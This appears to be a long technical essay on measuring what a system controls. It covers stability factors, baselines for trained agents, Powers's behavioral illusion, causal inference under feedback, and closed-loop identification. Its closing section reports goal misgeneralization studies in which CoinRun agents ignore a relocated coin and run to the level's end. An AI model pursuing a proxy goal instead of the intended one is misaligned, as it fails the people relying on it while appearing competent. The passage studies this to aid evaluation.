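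Overlapping or slowly changing samples can contain much less information than their number suggests. In a simulation for *When causation does not imply correlation*, pairs of unrelated, smoothly varying signals ran for a million time steps. Their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, where a million independent samples would have given 0.001, so the million steps were worth only about 1,900 independent samples. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe the same problem in brain-scan data.

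The control run's last value, 1.26, is above the threshold although nobody was controlling the square. It is also higher than two of the values IW produced while apparently moving the square on purpose. A single reading of 1.23 is therefore poor evidence of intention. The 5 percent figure could still be correct, since at that error rate about 30 percent of seven-period control runs would contain at least one value above the threshold.

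The alternation is much better evidence, because for both subjects every odd-numbered period has a higher factor than every even-numbered one. If the seven values were in random order, a split this clean, in either direction, would occur in 2 of 35 cases for one subject and about 1 in 300 for both. The control run has no such split, and its average is 1.00. This argument assumes only that windows from different periods are roughly independent, and it doesn't rely on the F-distribution.

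Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, give a sounder method for a single long record. They slide one series against the other and compare the correlation at the true alignment with the correlations at all the shifted ones. Shuffling the samples instead would be invalid, because it destroys the smoothness that makes chance correlations common. With 19 shifts in each direction, the correlation at the true alignment must exceed all 38 others to be significant at the 5 percent level. They prove that the false positive rate is then at most 1 in 20, as long as one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. This bound is higher than the 1 in 39 a naive count would give, because neighboring shifts are nearly copies of each other.

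An experimenter who generates the disturbance can make sure that it is stationary. The experimenter should also correct for the system's expected delay beforehand, because if a response comes five samples late, the strongest correlation will be at a shift of five.

### Other measures of control

The experiment that separated control of angle from control of distance used the logarithm of the stability factor, with the target's variance as the expected variance. On this scale, no control gives 0 and better control gives higher numbers. Logarithms are also better for averaging. Stability factors of 4 and 400 have a plain average of 202, which barely reflects the poor run, while averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 40.

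Root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance from a reference value, is easier to interpret because it keeps the variable's own units. *Nature of Control* tells users to practice until their error is below about 4 pixels. But calculating it requires knowing the reference value. The same demonstration suggests holding the cursor about an inch to the right of the target. The error measured from the target then rises to around 100 pixels, which looks like terrible control, while the stability factor stays high.

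With trained agents, the value at which an agent holds a variable may matter a great deal. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) compares two agents keeping a simulated reactor at a setpoint. One had a conventional feedback controller built in and counteracted a disturbance to the incoming chemicals. The other, which had only a learned policy and couldn't observe the disturbance, settled on a compromise that missed the setpoint both before and after the disturbance. Such an agent could hold the reactor very steadily at the wrong value and earn a high stability factor. Engineers would therefore want the root-mean-square error from the setpoint, and someone trying to find out what the agent is controlling would want both measures.

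Correlations are the most common statistic in this literature. In *DEMO1*, a teaching program described in Powers (1990), the correlation between handle and disturbance is around −0.95 over a run of 900 data points. It gets stronger with practice, and in Powers's 1978 experiments it normally exceeded .99 in size. Such a correlation is good evidence that the output opposes the disturbance, but it gives little information about how strongly. In the simple loop, the output is an exact negative multiple of the disturbance, so the correlation is −1 at gains of both 0.1 and 100, even though the do-nothing factors are 1.21 and 10,201 respectively.

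The correlation between the variable and its disturbance can also mislead. Marken's online game *The Test for the Controlled Variable* uses it instead of the stability factor to tell which of three characters the player is steering. This method works even when the reference value moves, and it works for people because most of the variation left in a variable they control comes from their own intended movement and tremor. In the simple loop, however, all the remaining variation comes from the disturbance, so the correlation is +1 however good the control is. A frozen policy without randomness may behave more like that loop than like a person.

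An experimenter can also estimate the gain by fitting a model. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 20 adults followed a moving target with a joystick in one-minute runs. Each person did 15 runs to fit their model, 15 more straight afterward and another 15 at least a week later. The model had four adjustable numbers: an output gain, a delay, a damping constant and the reference value, which was the distance the person was trying to keep between cursor and target. The estimates were consistent within each person (reliability between .88 and .98) and differed between people. Each person's own model also predicted their later tracking better than other people's models did.

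A fitted model can separate causes that the stability factor does not distinguish, such as a weak response and a slow one. In Parker and colleagues' model, the loop gain after settling is the output gain divided by the damping constant. However, the experimenter has to assume a structure for the controller. This assumption is reasonable for a wrist on a joystick, but a network with millions of parameters may respond weakly to small errors, strongly to medium ones and erratically to large ones. A single fitted gain would not describe any of these responses.

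### The speed of the disturbance

Engineers account for speed by measuring control separately at each frequency. Their sensitivity function, which they also write as S, is the effect of a disturbance with the loop closed divided by its effect with the loop open. Johansson's lecture course *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* derives it as 1/(1 + loop gain). This is the same expression as in the first section, except that the gain now varies with frequency and includes the timing of the response. For a disturbance of a single frequency, the do-nothing stability factor is 1/|S|².

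As an example, take a controller whose output changes at ten times the error per second, with a delay of 50 milliseconds before its output takes effect:

| Disturbance, cycles per second | Stability factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 253 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 1.0 |

At three cycles per second the corrections arrive so late that they add to the disturbance instead of canceling it, and the variable would be steadier with the controller off. At 30 cycles per second the controller barely responds. An experimenter who used only fast disturbances would conclude that the system either does not respond to the variable or destabilizes it.

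Better tuning can't remove this trade-off entirely. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains the engineer Hendrik Bode's result that, for a large class of feedback loops, the logarithm of |S|, added up over all frequencies, is exactly zero. A loop that suppresses disturbances in one range of frequencies must therefore amplify them in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, disturbances to physical systems are usually concentrated at low frequencies, so designers put the high gain there.

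A stability factor depends on both the system and the disturbance. The integrating controller in *When causation does not imply correlation* reduced a disturbance's standard deviation by a factor of 23.2, which is a stability factor of 538. The same controller would completely remove the error caused by a constant disturbance, given enough time. A report of a stability factor should also give the disturbance's size and speed.

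### Choosing a baseline for a trained agent

Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness by the reward an agent still collects when it is disturbed. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) applied noise, lasting step changes and brief impulses to the dynamics, actions and observations of trained agents, including one that balanced a pole on a cart. It recorded the average return, or total reward per episode. The return fell steeply once an agent could no longer keep the pole up, but brief impulses to the observations hardly affected it, even when they were very large. Because the return is one number for the whole performance, it measures how well the agents coped without identifying which variable they kept steady.

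To calculate a stability factor, the experimenter has to decide what "without control" means for a policy that always takes some action. In a simulator, the experimenter can define it in at least four ways.

| Baseline | What it adds to the disturbance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last action fixed | Nothing | Fails for tasks that need continual movement |
| Random actions | Random movement | Makes any calm policy look like a controller |
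| Replay actions from an undisturbed copy | Nothing beyond the normal run | Unstable bodies drift without limit |
| Replay actions from a copy with a different disturbance | Responses unrelated to the present disturbance | Nearly doubles the factor at high gain |

Holding the last action fixed works if the system was already at rest. In *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical plants, agents had to keep a reactor at 340 kelvin. During training, the temperature of the incoming material jumped to between 330 and 370 kelvin after 20 time steps, and returned to normal after 40. The experimenter could fix the agent's controls just before the jump and measure how far the reactor's temperature drifts. This method wouldn't work for a robot in the warehouse whose last action was "turn left", because the robot would go around in circles.

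Calculating the expected variance from random actions is easy to program, but it can make a policy that does nothing appear to control the variable. Suppose a disturbance contributes a variance of 1 and random actions contribute 3, so the expected variance is 4. Under a policy that does nothing, the observed variance is 1, and the factor (expected variance divided by observed variance) is 4.

The two replay baselines correspond to the two meanings of expected variance. In the simple loop, replaying actions from an undisturbed copy gives (1 + G)², the do-nothing version. Replaying actions from a copy that received a different disturbance gives G² + (1 + G)², Powers's version. This second baseline is also close to a test that compares correlations within trials with correlations between them. Yuan and Shou describe that test as valid when several identical trials are available.

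Replaying the undisturbed actions, as in the previous section, is usually the best choice for trained agents. The experimenter measures how far the disturbance shifts the variable from its undisturbed course in the open-loop run and in the closed-loop run. Over many starting states and disturbances, the factor is

**average (open-loop shift)² / average (closed-loop shift)²**

For the warehouse robot, with shifts of 1 meter and 5 centimeters, the factor is (100/5)² = 400, which corresponds to an effective gain of 19.

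Measuring shifts has two advantages over measuring variance along a single run. It works when reference values move, because whatever the robot would have done anyway is the same in both runs and cancels out, unless the disturbance also changes what the robot is trying to do. It also detects a constant push, which moves a variable's average but doesn't add to its variance over time.

That second advantage matters for the running animal in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. The paper's eight perturbations include forces of 5 and 10 newtons on the torso, gravity at 110 percent, and noise of up to 4 percent on the actions or 3 percent on the observations. A force on the torso is a disturbance in the test's sense. Stronger gravity also changes how the body responds to every action, so it alters the loop along with the variable. Noise in the observations doesn't act on the body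 directly, but a policy that controls the body's speed tightly will pass the noise on, as the thermostat did with the lamp's heat. That policy would get a factor below 1 because it controls well.

The main weakness of replay is that it works poorly for unstable bodies. If a small deviation doubles every 10 steps when nothing corrects it, its square is about 1,000 times larger after 50 steps and a million times larger after 100. The factor then depends mostly on how long the experimenter waited. Factors for different candidate variables are comparable only over the same period, preferably a short one.

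### Short episodes, delays and yes-or-no outcomes

In Powers's runs of about a minute, S for uncontrolled cursors wandered between +1 and −1 (0 and 4 as plain ratios). It settled near 0 only in ten-minute runs. Episodes for trained agents are often short too, and splitting them into overlapping windows doesn't solve the problem. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* used 300-step windows that started 50 steps apart, so each shared 250 steps with the next. Such windows are fine for tracking how a quantity changes, but 991 of them give far fewer than 991 independent measurements. It is better to run many separate episodes and treat each one as a single observation when estimating the uncertainty.

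If a simulator ends an episode whenever the robot falls, and the experimenter averages only over the robots still standing, the observed shift leaves out the worst failures and the factor comes out too high.

Because every response takes time, the experimenter should plot the factor against the time since the disturbance. Immediately after the disturbance it is 1 for any system, since the system has not had time to react. For the warehouse robot it might reach 400 within seconds. A language-model agent that checks a server every ten minutes will have a factor of 1 for outages lasting two minutes and a high one for outages that would otherwise last a day. Such agents also choose their words partly at random, so even two undisturbed runs differ. The experimenter has to measure this difference because it limits how high the factor can go.

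Variance is misleading for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that, under repeated disturbances, a server is running at 10 percent of checks without the agent and at 90 percent with it. If *p* is the proportion of checks at which the server is running, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. The stability factor is therefore 1, even though the agent has greatly increased how often the server runs. Comparing how often the server is down gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, which better reflects the agent's effect, but this ratio is only appropriate if "running" is the reference value. If the agent were trying to keep the server off, we would need the opposite ratio.

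Small numbers of trials are a problem here too. If the agent restores the server in 20 trials out of 20, the ratio is infinite, but a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent is still compatible with that record at the 95 percent level. Where possible, it helps to measure a quantity such as minutes of downtime instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

### What a factor near 1 can mean

A factor near 1, or below it, doesn't prove that the system isn't controlling the variable. Several of the examples above gave such a factor even though the system was controlling the variable, because the disturbance was too fast, the reference value was moving, or the noise was in the sensor.

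A system may also tolerate small errors. If the warehouse robot recharges only when its battery falls below 20 percent, draining the battery from 80 percent to 70 will have its full effect until the charge falls below 20. The robot still controls its charge, but only near that threshold. Other systems correct errors in only one direction, like a thermostat with a heater and no air conditioner. If cold and warm disturbances are equally common, the thermostat cancels about half of them, so its factor is about 2. That factor can be mistaken for weak control in both directions, even though the thermostat corrects cold disturbances well.

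The test can also miss control of one variable when the agent is busy controlling another. Powers counted 16 aspects of his four-cursor display that a person could hold constant, including a single cursor's position, the gap between an odd and an even cursor, and three cursors in a straight line. The handle moved in only one dimension, so a person could control only one of these at a time. A factor of 1 for the gap therefore means only that the person was attending to something else during that run. Similarly, a robot may let its distance from the walls vary when it is late with a delivery, but control that distance closely at other times.

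Finally, something other than the agent may hold the variable steady in both the open-loop and closed-loop runs. If a supervisor program restarts the server within seconds, the server stays up with or without the agent, and the factor is 1 even if the agent would have restarted it a minute later. Disabling the supervisor in both runs would give the agent an error to correct.

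## The behavioral illusion: open-loop analysis of closed-loop systems

In a standard psychology experiment, the researcher varies a stimulus, records the response, and treats the relation between them as a property of the subject. Powers argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that this is a mistake whenever the stimulus disturbs something the subject is controlling. The relation may be very regular, but it is mostly a property of the subject's surroundings. He called this mistake the behavioral illusion.

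### Where the regularity comes from

Suppose the output affects the controlled variable through some function g, which the environment fixes, and the disturbance adds to that effect:

q = g(output) + d

If control is nearly perfect, q stays at the reference value r whatever the disturbance does. Then g(output) = r − d, and therefore

**output = g⁻¹(r − d)**

The function g⁻¹, the inverse of g, gives the output needed to produce a required effect. The equation no longer contains the rule by which the subject turns errors into output. A researcher who plots output against disturbance gets a clean curve, but its shape reflects the inverse of the environment's function g.

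A linear case shows how little of the subject remains. The earlier sections assumed that one unit of output moves the variable by one unit. Now let it move the variable by *k* units, and let *G* stand for the system's own gain, the output it produces per unit of error. The loop gain is then kG. With a reference value of 0 and *o* for the output,

q = k·o + d

o = −G·q

Putting the first into the second gives o = −kG·o − G·d. Collecting the terms in *o* gives o(1 + kG) = −G·d, and therefore

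**o / d = −G / (1 + kG)**

When kG is large, the 1 hardly matters, *G* cancels, and the slope is close to −1/k.

| Effect of output on the variable | Slope at G = 10 | Slope at G = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no feedback) | −10 | −100 |
| k = 2 | −0.476 | −0.498 |
| k = 4 | −0.244 | −0.249 |

Without feedback, the slope is −*G*, which is what the researcher hoped to measure. At *k* = 2, making the system ten times as responsive steepens the slope by less than 5 percent, while doubling *k* roughly halves it.

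A researcher who knows *k* could try to calculate the gain from the size of the slope, *s*, using G = s/(1 − k·s). At k = 2, a slope of 0.490 gives a gain of 24.5, but 0.485 would give about 16 and 0.495 about 50. An error of 1 percent in the slope therefore leaves the gain uncertain by a factor of three, and an error of 1 percent in *k* has about the same effect.

The illusion depends on good control. If the disturbance changes so fast that the loop gain falls far below 1, the slope again approaches −G.

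### The bird, the rubber bands and the bent handle

Powers's example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, watching a bug move past. The head turns one degree for every degree the bug moves. If the head follows the bug exactly, the bug's image stays still on the retina. The turn therefore can't be the result of a chain of causes in which the image moves across the retina, the nerves pass on a signal, and the muscles turn the head by a matching amount.

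A loop that controls the position of the image needs only a tiny error to drive it. Geometry sets the slope at 1, because turning the head by one degree shifts the image exactly as far as a one-degree movement of the bug does, in the opposite direction. The slope would stay at 1 even if the bird's nerves and muscles responded unevenly, or differently from one hour to the next, as long as the gain stayed high.

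The rubber-band game works the same way. With equal bands, 10 centimeters of pull at one end cancels 10 centimeters at the other, so the controller's finger mirrors the experimenter's. Many viewers of the rubber-band video thought the volunteer's task was to mirror the experimenter. If the controller's side has two bands side by side, each centimeter of the controller's pull has twice the effect of the experimenter's, so 5 centimeters cancels 10. An onlooker would conclude that the controller had become half as responsive, although only the bands had changed.

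Powers tested the illusion on people by changing how a handle moved a cursor. The cursor's shift followed a cubic curve, so the ratio of cursor shift to handle displacement was three times as large at the edge of the handle's range as near the center. In convenient units, the curve is g(x) = x + 2x³, where x runs from 0 at the center to 1 at the edge. Moving the handle halfway to the edge shifts the cursor by 0.75, and moving it all the way shifts it by 3. A disturbance four times as large therefore takes only twice the handle movement to cancel. A plot of handle position against disturbance rises steeply and then flattens, as if the person were growing less sensitive as the stimulus gets stronger.

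Practiced subjects produced this curve. They kept the cursor as steady as they did with an ordinary handle, with a typical error of about 2 percent of full scale, and most noticed no difference. In a harder version, the handle's effect reversed near the center. A few people complained that the handle was broken, but they learned to jump across the reversed region and followed the inverse curve everywhere else.

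Powers applied the same reasoning to rats that press a lever for food, one pellet for every *n* presses. If a rat keeps its intake at 2 pellets a minute, it has to press 2*n* times a minute. Raising *n* from 10 to 20 therefore doubles the pressing, which can look as if the schedule itself made the rat work harder. Powers reported that pressing does rise with *n* and falls when the experimenter adds free food. The experimenter can use free food to measure the reference value, because pressing should stop once the free food alone supplies it. The prediction has limits because the effort itself becomes a disturbance on extreme schedules.

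### Causes without correlations

Control loops also cause problems for statistical methods that infer causes from data without an experiment. These methods search for a diagram of causes that would produce the observed correlations. Most assume faithfulness, which means roughly that if one variable affects another, the two will be statistically related. Richard Kennaway argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems routinely violate this assumption.

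In his simplest simulation, the reference value is constant, the disturbance varies slowly, and the controller's output changes at a rate of 100 times the error per second.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

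In runs of this length, a correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. So the only detectable correlation is between the two variables that have no direct link. Powers found the same pattern in people. The cursor they controlled usually correlated below 0.1 with both the handle and the disturbance. A researcher looking for the cause of the handle movements would have ruled out the cursor, although the disturbance could affect the person only through it.

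Collecting more data doesn't help, because this controller's error and output are uncorrelated in the long run. The output is the accumulated error, so the error is proportional to the output's rate of change. A quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its rate of change, because it rises through each value as often as it falls through it.

A controller whose output is proportional to the error is easier to detect. When its reference value is constant, its output has a correlation of −1 with the controlled variable. But when Kennaway varied the reference value in a simulation, the correlation shrank to −0.04. Unmeasured disturbances also hide the relationships between variables. In another simulation, output plus disturbance equaled the controlled variable exactly, but the analyst could measure only the part of the disturbance that made up 90 percent of its variance.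 Output plus measured disturbance then had a correlation of just 0.13 with the controlled variable, because the unmeasured part varied far more than the controlled variable.

The usual defense of faithfulness is that causal effects cancel only by coincidence. For example, exercise burns calories and also makes people eat more, but the two effects would balance exactly only at one precise ratio. *When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on causal inference in nonlinear systems, recounts the objection that living things have mechanisms for maintaining equilibrium, which make balanced values likely. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2008) showed that part of the faithfulness condition is testable and studied inference under weaker conditions.

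Kennaway tried one of these weaker conditions on his simulations, although it was meant for diagrams without loops. It required twelve correlations to be nonzero, but six of them were zero. He also found that the data always fitted some causal diagram without any violation, but never the true one, so an analyst would get a wrong answer with no warning. Zhang and Spirtes had used a thermostat as an example of a detectable violation. But Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, points out that their diagram has no arrow from the room's temperature to the thermostat, so it leaves out the feedback that a thermostat needs.

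Weinberger gives a better example, the governor on a steam engine. When the load drops and the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. A brief change in load affects the engine's speed at the next moment, which affects it at the moment after that, and so on, yet after enough steps the speed no longer depends on that change. This doesn't require separate paths to balance, so the defense that cancellation is improbable doesn't apply, and such cases should be common.

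Weinberger nevertheless considers them harmless. An analyst can use one model for the moments after a disturbance and another for the settled engine, and each is correct on its own time scale. Over hours, turning on the oven in a room with a thermostat isn't a cause of the room's temperature. This answer works well for someone who already knows that a governor is present and how quickly it settles. It helps less with an unknown agent, where the analyst still has to find the loop. Measuring faster may not be enough either. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times as fast as the controller could respond, the correlation between output and controlled variable was still zero.

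A missing correlation doesn't prove control, however. *When Dependence Disappears* describes predators that reduce the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle and increase it in another. The two variables look unrelated when averaged over both phases, although nothing is holding either steady. An experimenter can tell such cases from control by using the test for the controlled variable. Trying to fix the variable outright is less useful because, as Kennaway notes, a weak attempt is just another disturbance, while one strong enough to succeed pushes the system out of its normal operation.

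### How engineers identify a system in its loop

Engineers often need a model of a machine or chemical plant that they can't safely run without its controller. They have to build the model from data recorded while the controller was working, a method called closed-loop identification. According to *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024), the central difficulty is that the controller reacts to noise in the plant's output, so the plant's input becomes correlated with the noise.

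A lecture from Linköping University describes the direct approach as fitting the plant's output to its input as though the loop were open. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that when the noise is large compared with any signal the engineer adds, the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller. The plant corresponds to Powers's environment and the controller to his organism, so this is the reverse of his result, in which a psychologist who studies the organism finds the inverse of the environment.

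Recording the controlled variable as well as the output doesn't automatically solve the psychologist's problem. In the linear loop with a constant reference value, o = −G·q, so fitting *o* to *q* gives exactly −G. But real systems also vary on their own, through tremor or a moving reference value. Add a term *e* for this, so that o = −G·q + e, and write V_e and V_d for the variances of *e* and the disturbance. If the two are unrelated, the fitted slope is

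**(k·V_e − G·V_d) / (k²·V_e + V_d)**

| System's own variance as a share of the disturbance's | Fitted slope (k = 2, true value −10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 0.1 | −7 |
| 1 | −1.6 |
| 10 | +0.24 |

If a system that strongly corrects errors has enough variation of its own, it appears to amplify them weakly. The slope then approaches 1/k, which is another property of the environment.

The remedy is to use the disturbance, which is unrelated to *e* because the experimenter generated it. The slope of the output on the disturbance is −G/(1 + kG), and the slope of the controlled variable on the disturbance is 1/(1 + kG). Dividing the first by the second gives −G. At k = 2 and G = 10, this is −0.476/0.0476 = −10. Engineers call the corresponding method the joint input-output approach. The estimate loses precision because the experimenter has to measure how far the disturbance moves a variable that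 the system is holding nearly still. Engineers also use an indirect approach, in which they measure the response of the whole loop and use the known half to solve for the unknown half. The backward calculation of *G* from the slope and *k* was an example, and it was very sensitive to small errors.

*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) brought the common methods into one framework, where most differ only in how they represent the plant and the noise. The direct approach can work if the engineer models the noise correctly. A companion paper, *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999), showed how to set up the noise model to avoid the bias.

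Neural networks don't remove the problem. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a model fitted directly to closed-loop data can remain wrong even with unlimited data. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) instead fits the loop's response to an external signal, which reduces the bias but removes it only for linear systems. A trained policy is rarely linear, so the ratio above approximates the gain only for small disturbances around one situation.

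### The dispute over the power law of movement

When someone draws an ellipse, the hand slows down in the tighter curves, and its speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius. Researchers have found similar relations in walking, eye movements and crawling insects, and many regard this power law as evidence of how the nervous system produces movement. In 2017 Marken and the psychologist Dennis Shaffer argued that the law is a behavioral illusion. After two critical replies, they restated their case in a 2018 letter, *The power law as behavioral illusion*.

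One of their arguments rests on an experiment in which a person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a disturbance pushed the cursor. The cursor's path followed the law, with an exponent of 0.3, but the path of the mouse, and so of the hand, did not, with an exponent of 0.05. This is good evidence against explaining the law by the mechanics of the hand alone, at least in this task. But it is only one typical trial, and the law may still describe the path the person intended.

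Their other argument is mathematical. If V is speed, R is the radius of the curve, and D is a quantity calculated from the path's velocity and acceleration, then

**V = R^(1/3) · D^(1/3)**

Researchers fit the logarithm of V to the logarithm of R and leave out D. Marken and Shaffer say this omission produces the law, and that the exponent departs from 1/3 only to the extent that D correlates with R.

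Zago and colleagues replied that D depends on both speed and curvature, so the equation is an identity and explains nothing. The other critic, Martin Taylor, made a similar point. They seem to be right about this. Since D equals V³/R, the equation holds for any path at any speed. Someone who traces an ellipse at constant speed satisfies it, but has an exponent of 0. The identity therefore can't explain why people's exponents are usually near 1/3. An explanation would have to show why D stays nearly unrelated to curvature when people move.

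Zago and colleagues also pointed out that exponents vary with the shape drawn and that the orbits of planets don't follow the law. Marken and Shaffer confirmed the point about planets, but found a good fit for toy helicopters, thrown footballs and Frisbees. Earlier, Zago, Lacquaniti and Gomez-Marin (2016), in *The speed–curvature power law in Drosophila larval locomotion*, had found that most fly larvae follow the law with an exponent near 3/4 where humans have 2/3. (These exponents relate angular speed to curvature; the human value is equivalent to the 1/3 above.)

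Marken and Shaffer end by suggesting that people may control a perception close to D, since people who adjusted a moving spot until its speed looked uniform chose exponents near 1/3. If so, the power law would be a clue to a controlled variable, which is more than their title implies. In either case, the law isn't quite an example of Powers's illusion, because it relates two features of a single movement, while Powers's illusion concerns the relation between a disturbance and an output.

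An experiment with a robot arm suggests another possible explanation. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, feedback loops made the arm follow a point moving around an ellipse at constant speed. The arm matched the point's movement at low speeds. At the highest speed, about 400 millimeters per second, it could not keep up, and its movement followed the power law with an exponent of about 1/3. The point's own movement did not follow the law, so the loop's slow response must have produced it.

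Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, found no consensus on the law's origin and listed the statistical illusion as one of three views, alongside neural planning and the mechanics of the body. They also warn of a more ordinary artifact. In one simulation they describe, the usual analysis yielded the law from constant-speed ellipses after 2 millimeters of random noise was added. *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity* discusses the law for a trained policy that moves a simulated arm, but such a policy could match the human exponent without sharing the human mechanism.

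### What ordinary runs can hide

Suppose the warehouse robot crosses floors that slope sideways. A researcher who plots its steering against the slope will mostly be measuring how strongly the wheels turn the robot, so two policies whose gains differ by a factor of ten would look almost the same. If engineers fitted wheels that turned the robot twice as sharply, the same frozen policy would steer half as much, and the researcher could easily mistake this for a change in the policy.

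Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Researchers often train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. Suppose the activations encode the robot's sideways distance from its lane, with noise equivalent to 2 centimeters. In ordinary runs the robot controls this distance so well that it typically strays by only 1 centimeter. The best linear probe can then explain only 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the variance in distance. If the experimenter disturbs the robot so that it typically strays by 20 centimeters, a probe can explain 400/404, or 99 percent, from the same encoding. The score is low in ordinary runs because the distance varies little relative to the noise, but a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that the network doesn't represent the robot's position.

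A probe for the slope of the floor might do very well even if the robot has no tilt sensor. The steering command almost exactly mirrors the slope, so any activations that carry the command also predict the slope. Kennaway describes a similar mistake with a candle next to a thermostat. The furnace runs less when the candle is burning, so an investigator might look for the part of the furnace that senses candles.

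Attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, can also miss a controlled variable, depending on the policy. If the output is simply proportional to the current error, the error accounts for all of the output, however small the error is. If the policy accumulates errors in memory, each new error changes the output very little. In Kennaway's first simulation, a typical error changed the output by about 0.004 in each time step, while the output typically varied by about 1. An attribution for a single step would therefore attribute nearly all of the output to the memory. Tracing the contributions back through many steps should recover the role of the error.

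These consequences follow from the arithmetic of control loops, not from experiments on trained networks. They suggest disturbing a variable enough to make it vary before concluding that a network doesn't encode or use it.

### Opening the loop by replaying observations

An animal is hard to take out of its loop. Even if an experimenter shows it a recorded scene, it feels its own muscles move and may notice that the scene no longer responds. A network receives only the inputs that the experimenter supplies. The experimenter can record every observation from a run and feed the recording back to the same frozen network, so that its actions no longer affect what it observes. (The earlier open-loop run replayed the robot's *actions* to find out where a disturbance would carry it. Replaying *observations* serves to find out how the network responds.)

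If the recording is unaltered and the network's memory starts in the same state, a policy without randomness should produce exactly the original actions, which is a useful check. The experimenter then alters one quantity, for example by briefly making the robot appear 1 centimeter farther to the left, and measures the change in steering. Policies with gains of 10 and 100 had slopes of 0.476 and 0.498 in the closed loop, but their changes in steering here differ by a factor of ten.

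The experimenter can repeat this with shifts of different sizes to map the response function that the loop hid. The map would show whether the policy ignores small errors, corrects in only one direction or responds late. The position where the correction disappears is an estimate of the reference value in that situation. With camera images, though, the experimenter usually has to redraw the whole scene, which changes many cues at once, such as the lamp and the bay.

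Replay also omits the effect of the policy's actions on the variable. The experimenter needs to know the size and direction of that effect to tell whether a response amounts to control, because a thermostat wired backwards may respond to its sensor as strongly as one wired correctly. If the policy's gain is 10 and each unit of steering moves the robot by 2 units, the loop gain is 20, so 1/21 of a steady disturbance should remain. The experimenter can check this prediction by putting the policy back into the loop. A large mismatch would mean that the policy behaves differently when its actions affect its input, or that the linear formula is too simple for it.

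Long replays are harder to interpret. A policy that accumulates errors will steer harder and harder against a shift that never goes away, whereas in the closed loop it would have removed the error and stopped correcting. A network with memory may also respond to the mismatch between steering left and seeing a recorded scene in which it goes straight. Keeping each alteration short and restoring the memory before each one limits both problems.

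For a language-model agent, the recording is the transcript of a task. The experimenter can change one result, so that a program's checks appear to have failed instead of passed, and sample the agent's next command many times from each version. The difference between the samples shows how the agent responds to that result at that point in the task. The experimenter can't tell from this whether the agent would keep working until the checks passed, because the agent's repairs have no effect in a replay, and the rest of the transcript contains the results of commands that the agent might no longer give.

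## Disturbing the environment of reinforcement learning agents mid-episode

An experimenter needs a running environment to see whether a network's response achieves anything, because replaying recorded observations shows only how the network responds. The timing of the disturbance also matters. In the warehouse, an experimenter could move the lamp before the robot sets out, pick the robot up halfway and put it down 2 meters away, or tilt the floor so that the robot slides sideways for the whole trip. Moving the lamp beforehand shows where the robot goes, but the robot has no progress to lose yet. Displacing the robot or tilting the floor undoes some of its progress, so the experimenter can see whether it makes up the loss. The tilted floor is the harder test because the robot has to keep correcting for the slide.

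Most of the evidence about what trained agents pursue comes from experiments that changed the layout before an episode (one complete run of a task) began.

### The coin and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

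More varied training largely removed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels helped a great deal. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it also helps to choose training levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score.

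An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a count of coins collected needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues found that their trained agents missed a visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the agents weren't completely indifferent to it. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, but the difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. At the end of one level, the trained agent jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin behind it. Chance plays an even larger part in small mazes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an agent moving at random usually reaches an object before its 500 steps run out.

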